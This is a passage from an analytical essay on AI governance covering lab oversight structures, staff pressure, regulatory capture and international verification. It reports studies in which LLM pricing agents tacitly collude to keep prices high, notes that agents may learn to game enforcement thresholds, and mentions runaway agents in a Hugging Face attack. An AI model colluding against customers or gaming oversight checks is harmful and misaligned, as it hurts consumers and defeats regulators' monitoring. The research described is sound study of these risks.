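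The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. He said it had met no pushback. This is the best evidence that any of these structures has changed a release, although Not For Private Gain notes that the dates and reasons aren't public.

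The same group found no public sign that the Foundation had staff dedicated to overseeing the company, which leaves the committee's work to part-time board members. The committee has the right to stop a release, but it can't use that right against a danger nobody reports to it, and the group doesn't know whether anyone told the committee about the warning signs before the Hugging Face attack.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. California and Delaware gave the Foundation a year to have a second director who, like Kolter, serves only on its board, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Paul Christiano, whose definition of alignment appeared at the start, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

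The Foundation has a stronger financial interest in its company than Anthropic's trust does, because its grants depend on its 26% stake in OpenAI. If a delayed release lowered OpenAI's value by $1 billion, the Foundation would lose $260 million that it could have given away. Under the mission-only rule, directors must ignore this loss, but outsiders can't see whether they do. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

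### What a stock-market listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Public investors can't take control by buying shares, because a company owned by the seven founders holds one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, however many other shares Anthropic issues. The founders normally decide by majority how to cast that vote, so Amodei doesn't control it alone.

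This arrangement protects the founders from investors, whether those investors want faster releases or more care. Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on such matters through special shares, allotted almost entirely according to how much stock they have pledged to charity. A pledge reduces an employee's personal gain from a high share price, though someone who wants to fund a cause may still care about the price.

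The founders' power is meant to end eventually. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days, the company takes back their special share without payment after a further 450 days. The trust would keep its right to appoint directors, so its independence will matter more once the founders' power ends.

Listing also makes it easier to sue over the public benefit duty. Delaware normally requires shareholders who sue to own 2% of the company, about $22 billion of Anthropic's stock at the offer price, but $2 million of stock is enough if the company is listed. Shareholders can use the duty to complain about too much caution as well as too little. Anthropic prepares for complaints about too much caution by warning in its prospectus that decisions "may conflict with short, medium or long-term financial interests", as quoted in The Straits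 Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

A company has to pay its bills no matter who controls the votes. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). At its third-quarter rate, it would take in about $68 billion in a year. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing, so it could afford a pause of several months. A pause of several years would be much harder, even if the founders and trustees wanted one.

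The media scholar Dave Karpf considers Amodei's concern genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions. "He is not worried enough to delay going public," Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. Amodei replies to this kind of criticism by saying that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. The founders have also promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens their personal motive for speed but doesn't remove the pressure to pay for computing.

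OpenAI may go public in 2027 or sooner. The OpenAI Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up its sole right to appoint directors. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that this right and the safety committee's powers would remain after the company goes public.

### Pressure from staff

Employees can refuse to do the work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September and more than $6.6 million of yearly revenue per employee, by Mowshowitz's reckoning, so a mass departure would be very expensive. A single resignation usually costs a company little, and it may even make the company less careful, as in the example where the team leader's replacement valued testing less. A joint threat to leave is stronger and less risky for each employee, much like an assurance contract.

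The largest such threat brought back OpenAI's chief executive, Altman. The board fired him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and investors pressed for his return. He was back within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. The firing had put at risk a deal in which employees were about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, though many may simply have trusted Altman more than the board. Either way, the board had the legal right to fire him but couldn't make the firing last when its own staff opposed it. A trust or foundation could face the same problem.

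Staff and former staff won a smaller change in May 2024. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. After Vox reported this, the company dropped the practice. In both cases the pressure worked and also protected employees' shares.

Employees who press for caution act against their financial interest, and there is less evidence that this pressure works. The effect of recruits' choices in Amodei's "Race to the Top" remains unproven. In July 2026, AI employees published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI then paused some of its training, and in September Amodei published an essay of nearly the same name. This sequence is consistent with the letter having had an effect, but the attack on Hugging Face, also in July, gave the companies a strong reason of their own to slow down.

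Whistleblowers can have an effect without their colleagues' support, if they can bear the risk. Suppose an employee has $2 million of unvested shares, which she would lose by leaving, and sees a 30% chance that reporting a danger would cost her the job. Her expected loss from reporting is $600,000. A law that cut the chance to 5% would reduce this to $100,000. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred frontier developers from punishing staff who report a catastrophic danger, and has required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law's protection against punishment covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on a product team who notices the same danger may have to rely on more general laws.

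Protection also doesn't compensate her for the risk that remains. American securities regulators pay whistleblowers up to 30% of the money they collect in large cases. SB 53 offers no reward, but 30% of its maximum fine of $1 million would be $300,000, more than the $100,000 in the example. If the company is publicly listed, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act also protects employees who report fraud against shareholders. This could cover an employee who reports a false statement to investors about safety, but not one who reports a danger that the company has disclosed honestly.

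Pay can weaken outsiders' independence too. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an embedded evaluator who does similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs.

Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading, but most shareholders have to wait up to 180 days to sell the rest. Before then, a public warning that lowered the share price by 5% would cost an employee with $2 million of shares $100,000, and her colleagues would lose money too. Employees who have already sold shares can better afford to object or resign. The main restrictions on selling end by mid-May 2027. If more employees speak out or leave over safety after that, it will suggest that the risk of losing money had been keeping them quiet.

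## Rules for AI agents that trade and bargain for people and firms

Companies are starting to give AI agents work that staff used to do, including setting prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that airlines such as Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted generative AI tools to set prices. A pricing agent can serve its firm perfectly and still harm the firm's customers, because the firm gains when the agent keeps prices high and the customers lose. In the delegation games, by contrast, loyal agents left their own users worse off.

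### High prices without an agreement

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market in which four firms sell similar products that cost them 1 each to supply. At the competitive price of 1.33, each firm earns 0.08 and none could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. A monopolist that owned all four would charge 2.05 and earn 0.20 from each. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth earns 0.34 in that round. But if its rivals then return to the competitive price for good, it earns 0.12 less in every later round than if all four had kept charging 2.05. The cut is unprofitable overall if the firm values the next round's profit at more than 54% of this round's. Firms can keep to a safety agreement for the same reason, and the reasoning applies even if they have never spoken to each other.

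Emilio Calvano and three other economists showed in 2020 that learning algorithms can arrive at collusive prices without being told to collude. Their programs used Q-learning, which tries out actions and keeps a running estimate of how much each one earns. The programs could communicate only through prices. After hundreds of thousands of rounds, they were charging well above the competitive price. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too, and then both gradually returned to the high price.

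Some economists think that such programs may charge high prices only because they stop experimenting too soon, not because they collude. Customers pay the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. A better program would learn that undercutting rivals is profitable if the problem is poor experimentation, but it might punish undercutting more effectively if the problem is collusion. Evidence from German petrol stations suggests that the danger extends beyond simulations. Lee recounts that profit margins rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

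Language models don't need the long training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or revealing that the rival was a machine. The competitive price was 1.47 and the monopoly price was 1.92.

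When told that a lower price usually sells more, the agents still charged about 1.69 on average in the last 50 rounds. When the instructions repeated the profit goal instead, the agents charged even more, sometimes above the monopoly price. To find out why, the researchers restarted the markets from an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a single sentence. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the agent's next price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. The effects are small, but they are good evidence that the aim of avoiding a price war helps to keep prices up.

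Agents running on newer models still charge more than the competitive price. In February 2026, agents running on GPT-5.2 charged an average of 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. Their profits rose less, to about 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

Real competitors may use different models, so Lee tested mixtures of Gemini, Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. He used each provider's cheapest version with as little reasoning as possible, and ran each mixture in 20 markets of 200 rounds. In the last column, 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit.

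| Agents in the market | Average price | Extra profit, as a share of a monopoly's |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The GPT agents' prices mostly drifted so far above the monopoly level that many customers stopped buying, which also hurt the firms. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, and prices fell from there until the agents mostly stopped reacting to each other. In markets with a mix of models, Gemini tended to hold the price up, while Claude and DeepSeek charged a few cents less and earned more.

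The evidence that a variety of models protects customers is weak. The market with one agent of each kind was less collusive than the average single-model market, but the difference was not statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. There was also no significant difference across all the mixtures together. More capable models might behave differently from the cheap ones Lee tested.

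Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, and these agents never made one. Banning suspicious instructions would do little, because the instructions that raised prices looked harmless. Firms also can't rely on asking the model. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered no. Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department has warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." A regulator could require firms to test pricing agents in simulated markets against several rival models, since Lee's results depended heavily on the rivals. Punishing whichever firm raised its price first would work less well, because the firms that followed often gained more.

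### Published rules with penalties

Another approach is to regulate what agents do in the market, whatever their instructions. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, propose a system with three parts:

- A graph shows every status an agent can have, such as active, warned, fined or suspended, and every permitted move from one to another.
- A public file called a manifest states what agents may not do and what happens if they do it, in a form that software can read.
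- An engine monitors agents' actions, applies the penalties and records them in a log. 

Agents can also regain good standing by behaving well. Because the rules are public, an agent can work out in advance that breaking them won't benefit it, and an outsider can check whether the operator followed them.

Under Becker's condition, a penalty deters an agent from breaking a rule only if the penalty times the chance of detection exceeds what the agent gains. In the group's experiment, fines start at 35% of a firm's profit for the round and rise to 75% and then 100%. If collusion raises a firm's profit from $600 to $800 a round, the lowest fine is $280 and deters the firm only if the chance of detection is above 71%, while the highest fine is $800 and deters it if the chance is above 25%.

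Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) report the experiment in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. They used a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two firms could each make two products, one for $40 and the other for $50, and the product that was cheaper for one firm to make was more expensive for its rival. The firms could collude by dividing the market, with each making one product and leaving the other to its rival.

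The researchers compared three sets of rules. Under the first, the agents simply pursued profit. Under the second, their instructions also forbade collusion and warned that someone might be monitoring them. Under the third, the engine enforced the published rules and sent each agent a status notice every round. The researchers ran each set 90 times, split among six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, including pairs of the same model.

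| Rules | Runs with severe market division | Runs with strong or severe division | Average total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 71.1% | 79,829 |
| Written prohibition | 44.4% | 68.9% | 76,711 |
| Published rules with enforcement | 5.6% | 24.4% | 66,815 |

The prohibition made no reliable difference to market division, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with it than without it. Enforcement reduced division in all six pairings, mostly by punishing agents rather than deterring them from the start, since 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty.

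This is good evidence that these models respond more to penalties than to a bare prohibition, but weaker evidence that customers would benefit. The engine checks for concentrated markets and specialised firms, and the researchers measured success in the same terms. Two agents could pass its checks by splitting both products evenly while still producing too little. Some specialisation is also useful when each firm makes one product more cheaply. Lower profits don't show that customers would benefit either, because the fines caused part of the fall. The notices also advised agents to diversify, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. A fourth group of agents that received the notices without the fines would help separate the two.

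A simulation can expose rules that fail even under ideal conditions and show how particular models respond when detection is automatic and nobody can refuse to pay a fine. It can't show how often a real authority would mistake ordinary competition for collusion, or how firms would try to hide collusion. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may learn to game fixed thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out contracts and new competitors. Fines also work only if agents pursue profit. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) applies mechanism design to AI systems whose aims and abilities are uncertain.

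### Contracts between learning agents

Agents may be able to bind each other to agreements without a regulator. In *Get It in Writing* (2022), Phillip Christoffersen, Andreas Haupt and Dylan Hadfield-Menell let learning agents agree on payments before they play. One agent proposes a contract that specifies who pays whom in which circumstances, and it becomes binding if the others accept.

In the prisoner's dilemma where two companies each choose to be careful or hasty, an agent could play for each company. The agents could sign a contract under which an agent that is hasty pays the other 2. If both are hasty, the payments cancel out.

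| One agent's payoff | Other is careful | Other is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, no contract | 3 | 0 |
| Hasty, no contract | 4 | 1 |
| Careful, with contract | 3 | 2 |
| Hasty, with contract | 2 | 1 |

With the contract, each agent gets 1 more from care than from haste, whatever the other agent does. Both gain by signing, because each gets 3 instead of 1. Any payment above 1 would work, and nobody has to pay it because neither agent is hasty in equilibrium.

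Christoffersen and his co-authors prove a general version of this result. If the agents can see everything that matters in the game and have a wide enough choice of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives them the highest possible total payoff. In their experiments, standard learning methods also found such solutions, both in simple dilemmas and in simulations of traffic and pollution.

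The result assumes perfect enforcement, meaning that payments happen automatically and no agent can hide what it did, run out of money or leave the game. If an agent could prove a rival's haste only one time in five, the payment would have to exceed 5. An agent with less than that couldn't pay in full, so it might have to put down a deposit before the game began.

The highest total payoff also counts only the agents in the game. In Lee's market, the four firms' agents could sign a contract under which any firm that charges less than 2.05 pays each rival 0.06. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 would gain 0.14 but pay a total of 0.18 to its three rivals. The contract would solve the firms' dilemma, but their customers would face a stable cartel. Courts refuse to enforce such contracts, but an automatic payment system would carry them out unless its designers had excluded them.

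### Coase's argument, one premise at a time

Customers and neighbours would be safer if they had agents of their own in the negotiation. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Séb Krier proposes that AI agents could bargain for their users over externalities at very low cost. The idea goes back to a 1960 article by the economist Ronald Coase. In its usual form, the argument runs:

1. The law makes clear who holds a right, such as the right to make noise or to have quiet, and the holder can sell it.
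2. Bargaining costs nothing, and everyone keeps the agreements they make.
3. Each side knows what the right is worth to the other.
4. If the right is worth more to the side that doesn't hold it, some price would leave both sides better off.
5. The two sides will therefore agree on a sale, and the right will end up where it is worth most, whoever held it at first.

Suppose a company earns $100 a night by flying delivery drones over a street with 200 residents. The noise costs each resident 70 cents, or $140 in total, so quiet is worth $40 more than the flights. If the residents have the right to block the flights, the company can't offer enough to buy it. If the company has the right to fly, the residents could pay it 60 cents each to stop, which would give the company $120 and leave every resident 10 cents better off. But if negotiating takes even a dollar's worth of each person's time, nobody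 will negotiate.

If each resident's AI agent could negotiate for one cent, bargaining would cost the street only $2. This is the strongest part of Krier's proposal, because many externalities are too small for people to spend an evening discussing. But the free-rider problem remains. A resident whose agent refuses to pay still enjoys the quiet if the other 199 together contribute $119.40, and if most agents refuse, the drones will fly.

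### Private information

The third premise fails even when only two parties are bargaining. Suppose one household holds the right to quiet. A flight is worth v to the company and costs the household c. Each side knows only its own number and considers the other's equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An efficient rule would allow the flight whenever v is greater than c.

The rule could make honesty each side's best choice by giving each of them the whole gain from the deal. The company would pay c and the household would receive v. If v is 80 and c is 50, the company pays 50 and the household receives 80, so somebody else has to supply 30. The shortfall averages about 16.7 per negotiation, which is the entire gain from efficient bargaining. The organiser can't recover it with an entry fee, because a company with a v close to 0 or a household with a c close to 100 expects almost nothing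 from the negotiation and would stay away.

Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem shows that no bargaining rule can be both efficient and voluntary without outside money if the buyer's and seller's values are independent and neither side can be sure in advance whether a deal is worthwhile.

The loss may be tolerable. In this example, the best rule without outside money allows a flight only if v exceeds c by at least 25. It blocks 44% of worthwhile deals, but those have the least to gain, so the two sides still get 84% of the possible benefit. Competition also helps, since a company with many possible routes has less reason to haggle over one. Adding more people to a single decision makes the loss worse. George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that voluntary agreement on a public good can become almost impossible as the group grows, even when the good is worth its cost.

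Faster negotiation doesn't change any of this. AI agents would help more if they could prove how much a deal is worth to their users, for example by showing private records to a neutral program that revealed only whether the deal was worthwhile. The company could show its delivery accounts, but no record proves how much a household minds the noise.

### Wealth and threats

Bargaining also measures value by what people can pay. A poor family might be able to spend only $20 on quiet but refuse to sell it for less than $200. A drone flight worth $100 to the company will go ahead if the company has the right to fly, but not if the family has the right to stop it. Coase's conclusion that the outcome is the same whoever has the right at first then fails. Even where it holds, who has the right at first determines who pays whom, and drones will tend to fly over the people who accept the least money.

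*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), by Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, considers AI agents trading in markets that are partly separate from the human economy. It suggests giving each user's agent the same starting budget in a special currency. Bids would then depend more on how much users want something and less on how wealthy they are, as long as rich users couldn't buy extra currency. But equal budgets wouldn't help someone whose agent negotiates badly, so access to good agents would matter too.

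When bargaining is easier, so is making threats. Suppose a night of flights would lose the company $5 and cost the residents $140. The company has no ordinary reason to fly, but if it has the right to, it can demand $100 to stay away. Carrying out the threat on one street might cost it $5 and persuade residents of a hundred other streets to pay. An AI agent could send such demands to every street in a city.

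Giving the right to the residents would stop this, but each of them could then hold out for more. If the flights earn $100 and cost each resident only 30 cents, they are worth having. Yet if every resident has to consent and one demands $45, the company would have to pay at least $104.70 in total and would cancel the route. Letting a majority of residents accept the flights, with fixed compensation for everyone, would prevent this, but it would also override a resident who asked for $45 because the noise really did keep them awake.

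## When the rule-makers have incentives of their own

If a rule lets most residents of a street accept drone flights in return for fixed compensation, someone has to set the amount. The drone company wants a low amount, and has more reason than any one resident to get to know the official who decides. Standard mechanism design assumes a designer who wants the public good and keeps promises, but real governments compete with one another and are made up of people who need votes, money and jobs.

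### Who gains from a rule

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want. In outline, his argument runs:

1. A government can do things for an industry that its companies can't do alone, such as keeping out new competitors.
2. A rule of this kind brings a large gain to each of a few companies and a small loss to each of many customers.
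3. The companies therefore organise and follow the details, while most customers never hear of the rule.
4. Politicians need votes and money, so they pay most attention to groups that organise.
5. Regulation therefore tends to serve the industry it covers.

This outcome is known as regulatory capture. Suppose a licensing rule costs 100 million customers $2 a year each, and the money goes to four companies. Each company gains $50 million a year, enough to pay for a large team of lobbyists, but no customer would spend an evening fighting over $2. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former American airline regulator that approved no new major carrier in 40 years.

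David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, accuses Amodei of seeking regulatory capture. He called the rules Amodei proposed in November "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they wouldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk AI system, and about €71,400 a year to maintain it. The yearly cost is 3.6% of sales for a company that sells €2 million a year, and less than 0.001% for one that sells €20 billion.

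A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money. Suppose compliance costs every company $20 million, a newcomer would otherwise earn $15 million, and its arrival would cost the large company $50 million. The rule keeps the newcomer out, so the large company is $30 million better off than it would be without the rule. If the rule exempts small companies, the newcomer enters and the large company is $20 million worse off than it would be without the rule.

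Amodei replies that many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, according to Kahn's *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"* (2026). A Utah bill, HB 286, set limits of this kind. It covered only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

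Exemptions largely address the charge about startups, but not the one about bigger rivals. Meta is far above any such limit, so a requirement that the leading companies already meet could help keep Meta behind them. Exemptions also have a drawback, because people can download small models and customise them in ways that leave few safeguards.

### Lobbying in both directions

Large companies often support regulation. *Companies don't always oppose regulation*, by klementoninvesting, summarises Luca Macedoni and Ariel Weinberger's research on American lobbying between 1999 and 2020. Companies supported new regulation in about two-thirds of the reports that took a clear side, and those with a larger market share tended to be more supportive. Regulatory capture would explain this pattern, but so would large companies' greater need to reassure the public.

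AI companies have also lobbied against rules. In 2024, Meta spent about $24 million on federal lobbying, though not only about AI, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $0.7 million for Anthropic. In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an order that would have let companies voluntarily give the government up to 90 days of access to their most powerful models before release. The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls* reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks had called him to object. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reports that Musk and Meta deny this and say Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after he had decided.

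A plan for an industry-run regulator failed in August. In The New Indian Express, Sinha attributes this to calls from the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, who argued that the plan would entrench the three leading developers. Stigler's argument applies here too, since an industry can use the same advantages to block a rule as to shape one. The industry may therefore have influence even though there is no federal AI law. But the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, which suggests that Anthropic has little influence over that part of the government.

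Several kinds of evidence would help to tell capture from sincere support:

- **Exemptions.** A company that only wanted to keep out newcomers would oppose rules that exempt them.
- **Liability.** Townhall treated the absence of product liability from Amodei's September essay as a sign of capture, because damages grow with a company's products while audit costs don't. His November essay supports keeping liability alongside regulation, which counts against the charge.
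- **Costs accepted in advance.** Anthropic delayed its next model without a law requiring it to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date, but accepts that something probably moved, because Anthropic also reported a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.
- **Share prices.** If shares in the leading companies rose relative to their smaller rivals' whenever a strict bill became more likely to pass, it would suggest that investors expected the bill to weaken competition.

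The charge that Amodei wants to crush startups is weak on current evidence. Sacks has a better case when he questions Anthropic's choice of METR as an evaluator. In a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he calls METR "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". Motives also matter less than effects, because whether a company is sincere or selfish doesn't determine whether the rule it proposes will harm competition or save lives.

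### Threats a government would rather not carry out

Even an honest government may fail to punish a company it depends on, a difficulty economists call a commitment problem. Before a violation, the government wants companies to expect a severe penalty. Afterwards, the harm is done, and banning the company's model would hurt the hospitals and banks that use it. A company that foresees this can ignore the threat.

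Becker's condition shows how much it matters whether the government goes through with a penalty. In the earlier example, hiding a fault was worth €10 million to a company, and the regulator had a one-in-five chance of discovering it. The table adds the chance that the government then imposes the penalty.

| Penalty | Loss to the company | Chance the government imposes it after discovery | Expected loss from hiding the fault |
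|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | €60 million | 90% | €10.8 million |
| Ban | €500 million | 5% | €5 million |

The fine deters the company and the ban doesn't, although the ban would hurt it far more.

The US economy increasingly depends on growth in AI, as The Korea Times' *Trump touts AI boss pledge to self-regulate* (2026) notes, so the government has reason to hesitate before restricting AI companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, and the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. Both restrictions ended within weeks, after informal negotiations, according to Ramzanali and Lenhart's *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). Because the bargaining was informal, it is hard for outsiders to tell whether the companies addressed the government's concerns or the government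 gave way.

Companies can't rely on a government's promises of restraint either. The May order ruled out mandatory licensing, but Sacks worried that its voluntary tests would become mandatory in practice and that later administrations would abuse them. A president can also easily undo a predecessor's order, as Trump did on his first day back in office with Joe Biden's AI order.

Three devices can make a government's commitments more credible. The first is an independent agency, whose heads serve fixed terms and don't need to win the next election. Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, argues that the American drug regulator has legitimacy because it can't withdraw its approval rules whenever they inconvenience drug companies. But this independence also needs protection. In March 2025, Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission despite a law limiting the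 grounds for removing them.

Courts help if people outside the government can sue, because ministers can't drop those cases. An automatic trigger imposes a penalty unless someone acts to stop it. For example, a law could bar a developer from releasing new models while a required incident report is overdue. Triggers suit simple facts like a missed deadline better than judgements about whether a model is dangerous, because a false alarm would also set off the penalty. Legislators can also weaken triggers, as Congress repeatedly did with the automatic spending cuts it passed in 2011.

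A government can also make its threats more credible by depending less on any one company. If hospitals and ministries could switch to another model within a week, banning their current one would do them little harm.

Getting any of these devices into American law will be hard because a strict bill would probably have to survive a presidential veto (Londono, 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in the November midterms (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If every member voted, overriding a veto would take up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

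### When companies can move

Suppose two countries compete for an AI laboratory worth 12 in jobs and taxes. The laboratory goes to the country with laxer rules, or splits its work equally between them if their rules are the same. If it operates under lax rules anywhere, each country suffers an expected harm of 5.

| | Country B is strict | Country B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| Country A is strict | 6, 6 | −5, 7 |
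| Country A is lax | 7, −5 | 1, 1 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, with governments as the players, so both choose lax rules and end up with 1 instead of 6.

A country with a large market can escape it by regulating what companies sell there, wherever those companies are based, because its customers stay even if the companies move away. Such rules can also spread abroad, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". Suppose a company earns 30 from Europe, and meeting a European safety rule costs 10. Applying the rule everywhere would cost another 3 in lost sales elsewhere, while building a separate European model would cost another 8. The company therefore stays in the European market and applies the rule everywhere.

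Rules about how a company trains a model are more likely to spread in this way than rules about features it can switch off country by country. A company may also leave a market if complying costs more than the market is worth. In 2024, Meta withheld some new models from Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation. Rules tied to sales are also less effective at governing models that a developer uses only internally, such as the unreleased one involved in the Hugging Face attack.

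### Who overrules whom in the United States

American states also compete with each other, but Congress can override their laws, a power lawyers call preemption. If a federal law sets a floor, states can be stricter, but they can't use laxer rules to attract companies. If it sets a ceiling, states can't go further, which prevents a large state such as California from imposing costs on customers elsewhere.

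Sacks wants "one rulebook" instead of a patchwork of state laws, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. A single set of rules would spare companies the fixed cost of learning many similar sets. This would help small companies, but much less where state laws already exempt them.

The White House has opposed state rules even without a federal law to replace them. In February 2026, it wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286. The Republican-sponsored bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. In Congress, the original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, which were the core of the Utah bill. Lau and colleagues report that its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has been reworking it to override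 only weaker state laws. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes with approval, also wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards.

A floor also helps with the commitment problem, because a few phone calls may change a president's mind but won't stop every state's attorney general from enforcing state law. But one overcautious state could delay a useful product for everyone, which is a reason for a ceiling where the harm stays local and differences between states mainly add cost.

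### What the United States and China can verify

Nobody can overrule the United States or China, so any agreement between them will hold only if both want to keep it. After Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Amodei welcomed both steps, but neither limits what the two countries may build.

The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If runaway American agents attacked a Chinese network, China might think the attack was deliberate and retaliate. Both governments want to avoid that, so each has a reason to send honest warnings. But a government can't send a warning until it knows whose agents are responsible, and in the Hugging Face case OpenAI took nearly a week to find out. A country that attacked on purpose could also claim it was an accident.

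Limits on development would need much better verification. Sinha compares them with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests, which other countries couldn't detect from a distance. Later agreements capped missiles, which satellites could count. But from outside, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks just like one where an AI is answering users' questions. A first agreement would have a better chance if it limited chips, electricity supply or the building of large data centres.

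What each side thinks it would win also matters. Suppose each country has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first if both pause. Racing alone raises a country's chance to 70% but adds a 10% chance of disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to each country, and a disaster is worth −1.

| Value of coming second safely | Payoff if both pause | Payoff from racing alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.53 |
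| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) − 0.1 = 0.665 |

For the same level of risk, a country does better to race if it would get nothing from coming second, and better to pause if it would still share in new medicines and trade. Sinha quotes Trump as saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that if China led, "nothing else would matter". If the leaders believe this, a pause is worth less to them.

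Sacks said in June that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". Amodei wants to slow down while keeping the lead by restricting China's access to chips. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that he supports three bills to tighten export controls. Sinha objects that in the four-regime race model, a country that is behind stops racing when it fears a disaster more, not when it has fewer chips. That is a good reason to share evidence with China about accidents. But a larger lead can give the United States more time to be careful, so export controls and sharing evidence may work together.

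Governments that set export controls also have incentives of their own. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. According to licensing records reported by Lau and colleagues, the government had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then. One of the proposed bills would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, which would be harder to reverse than a Commerce Department decision.

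### If governments no longer need workers

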